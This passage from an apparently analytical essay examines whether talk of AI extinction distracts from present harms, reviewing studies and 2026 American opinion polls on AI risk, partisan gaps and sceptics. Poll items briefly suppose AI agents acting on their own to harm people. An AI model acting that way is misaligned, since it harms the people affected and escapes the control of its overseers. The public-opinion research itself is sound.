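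Even if this charge is true, it is only a criticism of how people divide their attention. Harm from present systems does not show that the danger of a future disaster is imaginary. The charge is also hard to combine with the autocomplete argument, because it assumes that present systems do enough harm to need urgent attention. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the Nature editorial, adds that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

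Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out in premises and tested each one. On their reconstruction, talk of extinction is supposed to have four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate the debate about policy;
- it helps companies to frame the debate around the future;
- it draws politicians towards laws about future systems.

For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract from present harm. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success explained both the investment and the fear of extinction. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on faked images and video but vetoed the bill on catastrophic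 risk. They concluded that the charge of distraction is "largely unsupported", but allowed that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent loss of control.

Their examples show that governments can work on both problems, but they don't show how much more governments would have done about present harm if nobody had mentioned extinction. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. By the standard that critics apply to AI companies, readers should take this connection into account, and then judge the argument on its merits.

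*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests part of the charge more directly, through three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a favourable analysis after seeing the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various dangers. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harm. In every case, people were much more concerned about immediate harm than about extinction.

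This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about present problems. Emma Hoes was careful to say that talk of long-term risk does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich. The experiments measured how members of the public felt after reading a few headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. But Gebru's complaint is largely about what companies, funders and legislators do, and legislatures have limited time to debate bills.

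Campaigners may instead struggle to hold people's attention with warnings of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting political activity, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They found that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that try to increase public engagement with AI, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work.

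### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans say they are worried about AI, even about the survival of humanity. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% were very concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival", 35% were somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

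Poll answers depend on how the questions are worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked different questions and found more negative views of AI than positive ones in all of them. He chose only surveys with random samples. Opt-in panels, which anyone can join, are cheaper but can be badly wrong, especially about young people. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, while Pew, Gallup and Ipsos recruit theirs at random.

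| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Bentley University, 4–11 May (in Roser) | 3,270 adults | Overall view of AI, with a middle answer on offer | 9% positive |
| Pew, 22–28 June (in Roser) | 3,488 adults | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% in the middle |
| Economist/YouGov, July | US adults, opt-in panel | Pace of progress | 63% too quick, 24% about right, 2% too slow |
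| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | US adults | Threat to human survival | 73% concerned, 25% not |
| AP-NORC, released 8 October | US adults | Pace of development | 64% too fast |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October (in Roser) | 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

YouGov's July figure on the pace of AI development and the October figure from Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) differ by only one point, although the pollsters found their respondents in different ways. CBS News' poll *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and want to slow development rather than stop it.

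The figures on extinction vary much more. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might wipe out humanity, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In March 2026, YouGov asked a similar question about technology in general, and only 41% were concerned. Six months later, the figure for AI in the Quinnipiac University Poll was 73%. Some of the increase may be real, since people had by then heard about the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. But Quinnipiac's wording, that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, was also easier to agree with. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 1% can sensibly be concerned about that possibility without believing it will happen.

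The public shares the distrust of AI companies. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned about human survival. At least 47% of Americans (73 + 74 − 100) must therefore distrust these leaders and still worry about the danger that some of them describe.

### Who the sceptics are

According to Quinnipiac's figures, a quarter of Americans are not concerned about AI threatening human survival. Since 86% of the public support independent safety standards, at least 11% must be unconcerned and still support them (25 + 86 − 100). That is at least two-fifths of the unconcerned, so many people evidently want safety rules for reasons other than fear of extinction.

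Liberals and conservatives have recently diverged in their concern about AI. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The one-point fall among conservatives is too small to be meaningful. For comparison, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points for its survey of 1,320 adults, and margins for smaller groups are wider. The 19-point rise among liberals is far too large to be chance. An opt-in panel may misstate the level of concern, but a change of that size between two surveys by the same company is more convincing.

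| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses at least some risk to society (University of Wisconsin, July) | 85% | 84% | 1 point |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June) | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| Technology may end the human race (YouGov, March) | 46% | 37% | 9 points |
| AI is advancing too quickly (Economist/YouGov, July) | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| The risks of AI are "very serious" (Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

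The first row comes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) and the last from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), in which 45% of independents also called the risks very serious. Democrats and Republicans hardly differ on whether AI is risky, but they differ a lot on how serious the risk is. Timing may explain some of this, because the widest gap comes from the latest poll, taken after President Trump publicly rejected calls for more regulation.

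Older data show a smaller political divide. Using data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. The personal characteristics in its model together explained only 8% of the variation between people. Sceptics were therefore hard to identify by age, sex or politics then, though they may now be somewhat easier to find among conservatives.

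Sceptics may also use AI less. In an earlier YouGov poll, 37% of people who never used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. Experience with the tools may make people take the danger more seriously. Frequent users may also be younger or follow AI news more closely, and the poll cannot separate these explanations.

### What the polls leave open

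None of these questions was about whether the risks are exaggerated or whether AI merely repeats text, so they don't show how many people accept the autocomplete argument. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's questions came closest. About 66% of its respondents knew that AI can give a wrong answer to a factual question, 68% knew that it can make things up even when connected to the internet, and 53% had noticed this happening to them. But people who know that AI makes mistakes could think it is a feeble text predictor or think it is powerful and unreliable.

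YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adults in the spring and let them choose several words for their feelings about advances in AI. The most common choice was "cautious" (54%), while 47% chose "concerned" and 38% chose "skeptical". Those who chose "skeptical" could have been sceptical about the promised benefits, the warnings or the companies, and many of them probably chose "concerned" as well.

People may also dislike AI because they think it is useless. Someone who believes that chatbots only fill the internet with rubbish could tell a pollster that AI will do more harm than good. But other answers suggest that many people think AI is capable and dislike it anyway. In March, 70% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, though some of them may not think it is capable, since an employer can replace a worker with a machine that does the work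 badly. The medical scan question is clearer because Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that the AI tool had proved more accurate than a person. Even then, 81% wanted both a person and the AI to read the scan, and only 3% wanted the AI alone.

In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Someone who thinks AI has no aims of its own can easily be among the 52%.

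People who say they are worried about AI also may not treat it as a priority. It is easy to tell a pollster that you are very concerned, or that you would accept slower progress. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, 84% were concerned about the effects of technology on misinformation, about twice as many as feared that technology would end the human race. Politicians respond to the issues that decide votes, and a fear that most people share may decide very few. That could change quickly. When The Argument discussed its own voter poll and what would make AI danger matter more to the public, one speaker said he worried that the answer was "a crisis".
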